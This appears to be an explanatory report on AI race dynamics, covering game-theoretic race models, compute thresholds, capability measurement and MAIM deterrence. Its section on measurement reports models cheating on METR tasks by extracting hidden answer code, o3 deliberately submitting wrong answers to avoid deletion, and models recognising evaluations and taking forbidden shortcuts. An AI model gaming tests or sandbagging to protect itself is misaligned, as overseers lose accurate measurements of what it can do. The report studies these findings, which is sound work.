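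For the group, that chip is worth buying even when the range of possible thresholds is 100 chips wide. It costs €1, earns the ten players €0.50 between them and saves them an expected €1.50. Disaster is still just as worth avoiding when the threshold is uncertain, but any one player's sacrifice is less likely to prevent it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no difference. If the same holds for AI, governments might agree to stop even if they dispute how many people a loss of control would kill, but not if they dispute which model would be capable enough to cause one.

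Cooperation does not always collapse when the threshold is uncertain. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a game in groups of five over ten rounds. Each player started with 40 tokens and would lose 90 per cent of any they had kept if the group contributed too little. When the threshold averaged 100 tokens, half of the group's total, uncertainty did not significantly change how much groups contributed. When it averaged 150, groups contributed less if they were unsure of the threshold.

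Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was around 150 tokens, not 100. They then contributed much more, but this may not have been enough. A group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the second half, so a group that had contributed only 50 in the first half could reach 150 only if everyone gave the maximum in every remaining round.

According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, even if its location is uncertain, than when they face no threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find groups do better when they know how likely each possible threshold is, while others find no significant effect.

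### Taking too much from a pool

People also take more from a shared pool when they are less sure of its size. In *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman asked group members to request points privately from a pool of random size. In this kind of game, everyone gets what they asked for if the requests add up to no more than the pool, and otherwise nobody gets anything. According to a summary of the research on Grantome, a database of grants, requests rise as the size becomes more uncertain, which makes the group more likely to end up with nothing.

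Self-interest alone can explain some of this. If five players know that the pool holds 500 points, they can ask for 100 each. Now suppose it is equally likely to hold anything from 250 to 750. A player who asks for one more point gains it if the pool is large enough, but otherwise all five get nothing. If each player maximises their own expected gain, they will each ask for 125, and the pool has only a 25 per cent chance of covering the total of 625. If the range is 0 to 1,000, they ask for about 167 each and the chance falls to 17 per cent. *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* describes two experiments with groups of five that support the main predictions of such a model. Another possible reason is that people take a wide range as a sign that the pool is large.

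### A danger from nature and a threat from a rival

The threshold in these games is a natural one. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries know where such a threshold lies, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to stay on the safe side of it.

Lowland's reaction threshold is different because Lowland chooses whom to punish. If only Upland builds its dam too high, Lowland bombs only that dam, so Upland can't free-ride on others' restraint. But Upland now has to worry about bluffs, misread signals and whether Lowland will attack even if Upland holds back.

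The chip game describes a reaction threshold better when several allies provoke the same rival. Each government that armed Ukraine added to a total that Russia might have reacted to, and no single delivery was likely to be decisive. The game also describes a hazard threshold in AI, if every company's advance adds to a danger to everyone.

But players in the laboratory could not win anything by going further than the rest, as a competitor in a race might.

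### When fear of disaster can hold both sides back

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model in which two countries each choose between normal development and faster development with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one speeds up, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

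Mutual restraint is stable if

(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by speeding up alone. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. If both countries are careful, each can expect 60. A country that speeds up alone can expect 76 minus *c*. If *c* is 10, that is 66, so both will speed up and each will end up with only 50. If *c* is 20, it is 56, and neither has a reason to speed up first.

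However, racing is also stable. If *c* is 20 and the rival is already speeding up, a country gets 40 by joining in and 24 by staying careful. This gain of 16 is the same however large *c* is, because the country's own restraint can no longer prevent the cost. A large *c* makes an agreement possible, but each side must still believe the other will keep it.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that takes many rounds, in which careful and hasty programmes earn different returns along the way. Let *p* be the chance that a round ends without AGI, *C* the return per round when both are careful, and *F* the return to a country that speeds up alone. If each country picks one policy and sticks to it, restraint is stable when

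((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

In the example with *c* at 10, the term in square brackets is 6. Being careful must therefore earn about 0.7 more per round than speeding up alone if *p* is 0.9, and 6 more if *p* is 0.5. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI comes closer, at least when the prize is large compared with the risk. Companies that speed up may well earn more in the meantime, and then the condition fails whatever *p* is.

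The threat of retaliation can help competitors hold back together. If one breach sets off a permanent race, and AGI is probably still far off, the threat can work as long as both countries do better being careful together than racing together. But it works only if each can detect a breach.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts from a race already under way, and its conclusion is bleaker. The leader pays *I* to deploy AGI. With probability π the system is safe and creates value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. Leading is better than following when

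*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

*D* cancels out, as we saw when comparing this race with a nuclear first strike. But the leader can expect to gain overall only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

In the paper, the *suicide region* is the range of values of *V* that meet the first condition but not the second. If *I* is 1, π is ½, *D* is 100 and the winner takes everything, the region runs from 2 to 102. With a prize of 50, leading is worth −26 on average and following is worth −50, so both players rush to deploy even though each expects a loss. Raising *D* to 1,000 extends the top of the region to 1,002 but doesn't slow either player down.

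Both players would get 0 if neither deployed, but the model includes no comparison between that outcome and leading. Suppose instead that a player sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival would also hold back. Deploying is then worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 12 when *D* is 100, or 102 when *D* is 1,000. The size of the disaster therefore matters again if a player has even slight doubt that its rival will deploy.

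The outcome in the model gets worse if each player thinks its own system is safer. If you put your chance of success at 50 per cent and your rival's at 40, deploying first seems to reduce the risk for everyone, so the more you fear disaster, the more you want to hurry. With *D* at 100, you would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Both players can reason this way, although at least one of them must be wrong.

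The paper proposes two remedies. A regulator could make developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. That cost falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out, but closing the suicide region would require a deposit of twice *D*, which the paper concedes nobody could pay if *D* is global ruin. The other remedy is to share the prize. Promising the runner-up 10 per cent raises the first threshold only from 2 to 2.5, and the runner-up would need 49.5 per cent to prevent all socially harmful deployment in the example. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to honour that promise.

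### Four strategic worlds

A third model leaves more room for restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and wins causes none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and each state suffers harm *C* in a catastrophe.

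A state should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

*C* > (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ)) *q* − 1,

and it should pause even alongside a rival that races if

*C* > (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*^(0.15/σ) − 1) *q* − 1.

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain it is that greater capability will decide the race. These conditions produce four "worlds". The table shows where each lies if the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1:

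| World | Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe, where a safe win is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6, if the states are level |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9, if they are level |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9, if they are level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 1.0 to 3.7, if the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both pause |

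In the Subversion world, the leader can be careful and still probably win, while the laggard has little chance unless it takes risks. A leader that assumes its rival shares its caution may therefore be wrong, even if both fear catastrophe equally.

A smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. If a safe loser still gets 0.3, two evenly matched states can sustain a joint pause once *C* reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. A higher σ has a similar effect.

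Roussel and colleagues suggest that such a pause may be closer than people assume, because experts, governments and the public have become more worried since 2023. But opinion polls do not measure the value of *C* that a president would put into the formula. The model's definition of a pause is also a problem, because a state that pauses can still win. If two evenly matched states both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, only more safely. The model therefore applies more to careful development than to a real moratorium, under which nobody would win.

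### Is it safer not to know who is ahead?

*Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) is the best-known early model of an AI race. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the most skill and speed combined wins, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Surprisingly, the risk can rise when the teams know more about each other.

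Suppose there are two teams, each equally likely to have any skill between 0 and 1. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI turns out safe. Its score is its skill plus the safety it gave up. Each team thinks losing is as bad as disaster.

If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both skills, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. At any higher level, the laggard could overtake it by dropping nearly all precautions. The lead is one-third on average, so the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

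Uncertainty reduced cooperation in the chip game because players didn't know where the threshold for disaster was, which made each one's restraint less likely to prevent it. Here uncertainty has the opposite effect because the teams don't know who is ahead, which makes cutting corners less certain to win them the race. A high σ in Roussel and colleagues' model helps for the same reason. Competitors would therefore be safest if they knew exactly where the hazard threshold was but little about how close the race was.

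Inspectors may not be able to reveal the first kind of information without the second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that monitoring calms a race when it shows that the rival is far behind, but may set off a sprint when it shows that the rival is almost ready. Still, some inspection is necessary in the RAND model because each side has to know that the other is taking precautions. Inspectors could in principle confirm that safety tests took place without publishing the scores.

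Abraham and colleagues cite Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) as a study of how to promote cooperation by changing what competitors know. Roussel and colleagues cite it to support the idea that cutting corners is most tempting when two states are nearly level. News that a rival is far behind should therefore be less dangerous than news that it has almost caught up.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what happens if one side holds back while the other goes on. In the suicide-region model, holding back achieves nothing, because the other side deploys an equally dangerous system. The same is true in the RAND model once one country has sped up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the careful side might still win and prevent the disaster. If two states are level and σ is 0.1, a state that pauses against a racing rival still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and that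 chance is worth more the worse the disaster would be.

Whether a careful developer can prevent a disaster by finishing first is partly a question of fact. It may do so if danger depends mainly on how the first superintelligence is built, but finishing first might achieve little if a second developer could build a dangerous system a month later. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends with the first success, but concede that the loser may continue.

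The size of the prize matters in all three models. Racing is much less attractive if the runner-up can easily copy the winner's work or benefit from it. In the RAND example, raising *B* from 20 to 60 cuts the gain from abandoning restraint from 16 to 8, so a cost of 10 is enough to make restraint stable. A government that exaggerates what the winner will gain therefore makes a race more likely, even if it describes the dangers accurately.

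A disaster that falls on everyone cancels out when a player compares leading with following, but a rival's attack on the leader does not. In the suicide-region example, an expected loss of 20 from sabotage would raise the prize needed for deployment from 2 to 42. A reaction threshold could therefore restrain a race that the hazard threshold cannot, as MAIM's proponents hope. It could also cause a war over a system that would have been safe.

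None of these models has a hazard threshold at an unknown level of capability. Each attaches a risk to a choice such as racing or deploying. We therefore cannot use them to work out the level at which two states should stop, or whether disagreement about that level would wreck an agreement as it did in the chip game.

### What people do when they play the race

Role-playing games are meant to capture some of the ways real governments argue internally, make deals and change their minds. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies over several years of AI development, while facilitators decide the consequences of their choices.

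*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games, held over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, more often than the suicide-region model would predict. But they had trouble making the agreements robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Cybersecurity, which the formal models leave out, was also important. A lead is worth less if a rival can steal it, and a less cautious competitor may still steal the best model of a developer that stops early.

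These games are better at revealing neglected problems than at measuring how likely restraint is. Most of the evidence is what facilitators noticed, and the facilitators also helped decide how the simulated world responded. If they think races are dangerous, their rulings may make races in the game end badly. Players may cooperate more readily than real leaders would because they don't answer to voters or shareholders, or they may take bigger risks because nobody will die. To learn how an uncertain threshold affects an agreement, researchers would need to run the same game many times with and without that uncertainty, as Barrett and Dannenberg did in their poker-chip experiment.

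## How do thresholds in AI development differ from military ones?

In the autumn of 1950, United Nations commanders in Korea misjudged how China would react, but they knew where their own front line was. A company that builds frontier AI may not know how far it has advanced. The game-theoretic models of an AI race leave out this uncertainty, but a developer that wants to stop below a threshold has to account for it.

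There are other differences too:

| | A military advance | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| What advances? | Troops, territory or weapons | The abilities of AI models, which have no agreed unit |
| Who decides? | Governments and their commanders | Mostly company executives, within limits that governments set |
| Who can see it? | Both sides see most large movements, but may miss secret work | The developer sees most; outsiders see released models and published scores |
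| How fast does it move? | Weeks for an offensive, years or decades for a major weapon | Months from one leading model to the next |
| Can the actor undo a step? | Often: troops can withdraw, and crews can destroy missiles while inspectors watch | Hardly: a company can stop using a model but cannot easily prove that no copies remain |
| Who suffers beyond the threshold? | Mainly the countries at war and their neighbours, unless the war is nuclear | After a rival's attack, mainly the two countries; after a loss of control, possibly everyone |

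The faster a capability develops, the sooner an estimate goes out of date. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that work on the first of the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should end in 2031, so a rival has a decade to prepare. By contrast, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the best AI models improve each year by about as much as OpenAI's GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5.

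Progress can also be faster than a sensible forecast. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, predictions would have come close to laboratory measurements in the 2070s. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached that level in 2020.

Reversing a step is harder in AI development because a model is a file that can be copied. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Lowland can see when Upland takes ten metres off its dam, but a developer that deletes a dangerous model may have no way to convince a rival that it kept no copy.

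### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one test set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's set-up uses features the company designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. These features made more difference than the amount of reasoning did. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in this set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none".

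Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the other to see how well a model does with its maker's own tools. A developer worried about a hazard threshold should care more about the higher score, because the danger depends on the most a model can do. But the developer can't be sure it has found the best set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described how much similar features had raised the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose first scores had greatly understated what it could do.

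Outsiders can make the opposite mistake. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's figure came from the standard set-up, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The Next Web's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the same set-up, the gap was 55 points, not 92.

### Eleven hours or 270

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks to estimate its time horizon, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

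Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. The horizon is over 270 hours if METR counts them as successes, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, if it leaves them out.

It isn't obvious whether a cautious developer should use the figure of 11.3 hours or 270 hours. Breaking into the answer key doesn't show that a model can do the task, but it does show another skill, arguably a more worrying one. If the horizon doubles about every five months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the gap between the two figures is nearly two years of progress.

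The fisheries formula for a safety margin suits this kind of error because it applies to an actor unsure of its own position. The interval from 5 to 40 hours corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.53. If models became dangerous at a horizon of exactly 100 hours, a developer would have to stop at a measured 42 hours to be 95 per cent sure of staying below that, allowing only for statistical error. If the true horizon might be 24 times the measured one, as the two ways of counting suggest, the developer would have to stop at about 4 hours.

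METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It could still judge from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This approach is reasonable, but it assumes that the new model follows the trend.

### Models that recognise a test

Many AI models can tell a test from real use, so a model's behaviour may change when someone tests it, unlike the height of a dam, which stays the same when someone measures it.

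In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test. Given one random record from a test and one from real use, the models would pick out the test 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than their company's older ones. The experiment did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models had almost no ability to recognise tests until recently, but came close to American ones within a few months.

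Some AI models deliberately underperform on tests to look less capable than they are, which is called *sandbagging*. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted wrong ones.

Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse behaved than it is. In an OpenAI study of six models, all six respected warnings less often in a test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's aim seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed the aim correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports these figures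 and adds that the study matched tests to real cases only approximately.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's models that suggests the opposite. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of forbidden shortcuts from 34 to 7 per cent but hardly affected the previous version. peralice calls the result very tentative.

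Since the error can go in either direction, a developer cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every score. Tests are still somewhat informative, because models that did better in the test in OpenAI's study also tended to do better in real use. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. The error may therefore grow as a developer approaches a threshold, when the developer most needs an accurate measurement.

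Researchers may not notice this. O'Brien cites British government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified 80 per cent of evaluations but mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations but mentioned them more often. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has said its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

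Using a model reveals things that tests miss, but the model has to be built first. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and it paused access while it wrote new tests (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

### Computation as a line

Lawmakers have therefore often based thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is easier to count. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that American rules on investment abroad also use such thresholds. None of these laws forbids training a larger model. Barnett describes a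 stricter regime, in which states would prohibit training above a set amount and check one another's chips.

A developer can work out how many operations training will take before it begins. A common rule of thumb multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold. Inspectors could compare this figure with the number of chips the company used and how long it ran them. Unlike a test score, the total does not change if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

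The only reason to stop at 10²⁵ training operations rather than 1.1 × 10²⁵ is that 10²⁵ is a round number. Counting training operations also leaves out much that makes a model capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the legal thresholds it compares covers *inference*, the computation used to run a finished model. A model that reasons for longer or makes many attempts can do more. By that paper's estimate, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations may need only 10²⁴ if the developer uses enough computation for inference. A developer can also start from an existing model. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

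### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose a treaty limits the amount of concrete in Upland's dam instead of the dam's height. Upland obeys the treaty, but every year its engineers learn to build a higher dam with the same amount.

A fixed cap on computation becomes less strict as training methods improve. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a developer that stays at a cap of *C* has an *effective computation* of *C* × *g*ᵗ after *t* years, meaning it can do what would have taken that much computation at the start. If efficiency triples each year, the same cap permits nine times as much effective computation after two years. The government would then have to cut the cap to a ninth of its original level to keep the limit as strict as it was.

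Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for current estimates of *g*. The table shows what this means for a cap of 10²⁶ operations:

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective computation after two years | Cap needed by then to stay as strict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times the original | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10²² |

A government that had to choose a schedule of cuts today could therefore be wrong by a factor of 400 within two years.

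The cap might slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the design that most language models now use, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale. If much of the measured progress came from growing computing budgets, efficiency might improve more slowly once the budgets stopped growing. But this is an inference from past data, and a company under a cap would have more reason to look for efficient methods.

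Barnett would lower the cap on training computation as methods improve and restrict research that weakens it. Otherwise, he argues, dangerous models might eventually need so little computation that someone could train one on a single consumer graphics card. But each cut would reopen the negotiation. Rivals can come to respect an arbitrary line because it has stood for years, and a cap that has to fall by two-thirds or more every year would never gain that authority.

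A capability limit would not drift in this way, but it would have the measurement problems that made computation attractive. One compromise is to use computation to decide which models need close examination, and capability tests to decide what their developers may do next. However, a model that stayed under the computation limit because of better methods would still escape examination.

### Several racers in one country

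Upland has one government and one dam, whereas the United States has several companies at or near the frontier. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier moves 0.55 units a year, which is a gap of four or five months. If the leading company stops, another may soon pass the point where it stopped, so one company's precautionary limit does little to keep its country below a rival's reaction threshold.

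Suppose Washington promises Beijing that no American company will go beyond a certain level, and each of five companies has an 80 per cent chance of complying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is 33 per cent. In practice they would not be independent, since a company that sees a competitor break the limit has a strong reason to do the same.

A government can fine or close an AI company that breaks a common limit, a remedy that rival states lack against each other. The government may be reluctant to do so if it thinks a foreign rival will carry on.

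Commercial motives also affect what companies tell the public. An army often gains by hiding its strength, while a company seeking customers and investors gains by seeming ahead. The company may also play down the dangers of the models it promotes to avoid regulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) therefore urges governments to build the expertise to assess capability claims without relying entirely on companies' assurances.

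Outside testers depend on those companies too. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that rested on confidential information. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations, including METR, access to some of its internal resources. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but argued it fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

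Foreign governments may pay little attention to who owns a company. Generous and colleagues, writing from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe Chinese AI companies as tightly integrated with China's armed forces, but complain that their own government can make little use of the most powerful American models. Chinese military researchers saw American state power even in the board-game program AlphaGo. Each side may therefore treat the other's companies as part of the state, even though it knows how loosely it controls its own. It could then mistake a launch that executives timed to please investors for a government's decision to advance.

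### The nuclear comparison

The contrast is weaker if we compare AI with a nuclear programme instead of an advancing army. Nuclear latency also grows gradually, as Iran's did. It is dual-use, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. It is also partly hidden, and bombing a plant does not remove what its engineers know.

Even the drifting cap has a nuclear precedent. The 2015 deal limited the number of centrifuges Iran could use for enrichment, but a newer model can do the work of several old ones, so the deal also restricted research on advanced centrifuges, much as Barnett proposes for training methods. Commercial firms also helped spread nuclear technology. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme.

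For reaction thresholds, Iran is probably a better guide to AI than Korea. Iran's rivals had to infer its intentions from imperfect evidence of its capabilities, and they attacked at a level of enrichment they had tolerated for four years. The nuclear record also offers some hope because, as Generous and colleagues point out, even rival powers cooperated to maintain the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

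The comparison is much less helpful for the hazard threshold. A model that could automate AI research might speed up progress just by running, whereas enriched uranium does not help design better uranium. Each bomb also needs its own fissile material, but a second copy of a model costs almost nothing. AI has no agreed counterpart to weapons-grade enrichment. Barnett concludes that governments may not know when they are about to pass a point of no return and should act early. People who see AI as a powerful but normal technology would reply that there may be no such point.

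Uranium is also far easier to measure than AI capability. Two laboratories that analyse the same sample should agree on how enriched it is, whatever equipment they use. Even after the IAEA lost access to Iran's stockpile, it could say to a tenth of a kilogram how much was unaccounted for.

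## Would a state attack a rival's AI project, and at what point?

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants before Iran had built a nuclear weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to treat a rival's AI project similarly. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI at the time. They call their theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under this theory, a state that tries to dominate others through AI must expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

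### Why a rival might not wait

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans lose control of it, China suffers along with everyone else. If they keep control, they may soon have weapons that China cannot withstand, such as a means of tracking every missile submarine. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China would rather disable the project than wait to see which happens. American promises could at best remove the danger from such weapons. They would not prevent an accidental loss of control, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think that even America's allies would have reason to worry.

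The theory also requires sabotage to be feasible. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are hard to protect. Building them underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the work before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore claim that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position, whether or not they sign a treaty.

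They arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage and covert sabotage, rises to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and ends with threats to things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Several measures are meant to keep a conflict on the lower rungs:

- Rivals explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war.
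- They build large data centres far from cities.
- They agree not to fortify them. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, by which the superpowers limited their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other.
- They let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The inspectors might themselves be AI systems that report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets.
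- They stop the smuggling of AI chips, because deterrence works badly against reckless groups.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify it. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which satellites would easily spot. The standoff they propose is meant to last only until states can check on each other well enough to develop AI more safely.

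### Seven conditions for deterrence

The reaction threshold that Hendrycks proposes is an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people and build their own successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that this line would hold, although it is not squeamish about force. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a moratorium that states would enforce, if necessary, by bombing data centres. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and applies them to the proposal:

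| Condition | How MAIM fares, according to MIRI |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot reach its goal without crossing the red line | Barely: a recursion may come just before a decisive advantage |
| The other side can monitor the line | No: even developers often cannot predict what their next model will do |
| The other side can state the line clearly | Poorly: AI's contribution to research grows smoothly |
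| It is able to carry out its threat | Doubtful: sabotage would probably delay a project, not end it |
| It is willing to carry out its threat | Doubtful for open attacks, though starting with small ones may help |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Doubtful: a delay is a small price for world dominance |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Partly: the stakes may make leaders cautious or make them gamble |

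The first three conditions concern where the line is. MIRI thinks a recursion may move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond, so waiting for one leaves almost no safety margin. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. But nobody has observed this process, so a government that waits depends on untested projections being right.

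An earlier line that banned the abilities needed for a recursion might cover nearly every new frontier model, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can also add abilities after training by giving the model better tools. MIRI would move the line back much further, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. That would be easier to monitor but, like "no dam", would give up a great deal that may be safe.

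MIRI also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspectors. But China can hardly threaten to attack when a certain line is crossed if it needs the inspectors to see whether that has happened. It would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, and the United States might treat that as blackmail.

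MIRI's doubts about sabotage are based on weaker evidence. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises MIRI describes, the two sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but never stopped it.

A delay may be enough, though, if the rival's main fear is domination. For example, sabotage that delays the United States by six months would erase a six-month lead. If the rival instead fears that someone will lose control of AI, a delay only postpones the danger, unless researchers use the time to make AI safer.

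### False alarms

Iran's attackers had years of inspection reports to go on. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, argues that outsiders will have much less information about AI projects. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was building a national cloud-computing service. Or they might count the chips correctly and miss a new training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built far more cheaply than leading American ones, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

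Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival starts a recursion. An intelligence agency would notice 90 per cent of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance that the recursion is real is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27 per cent.

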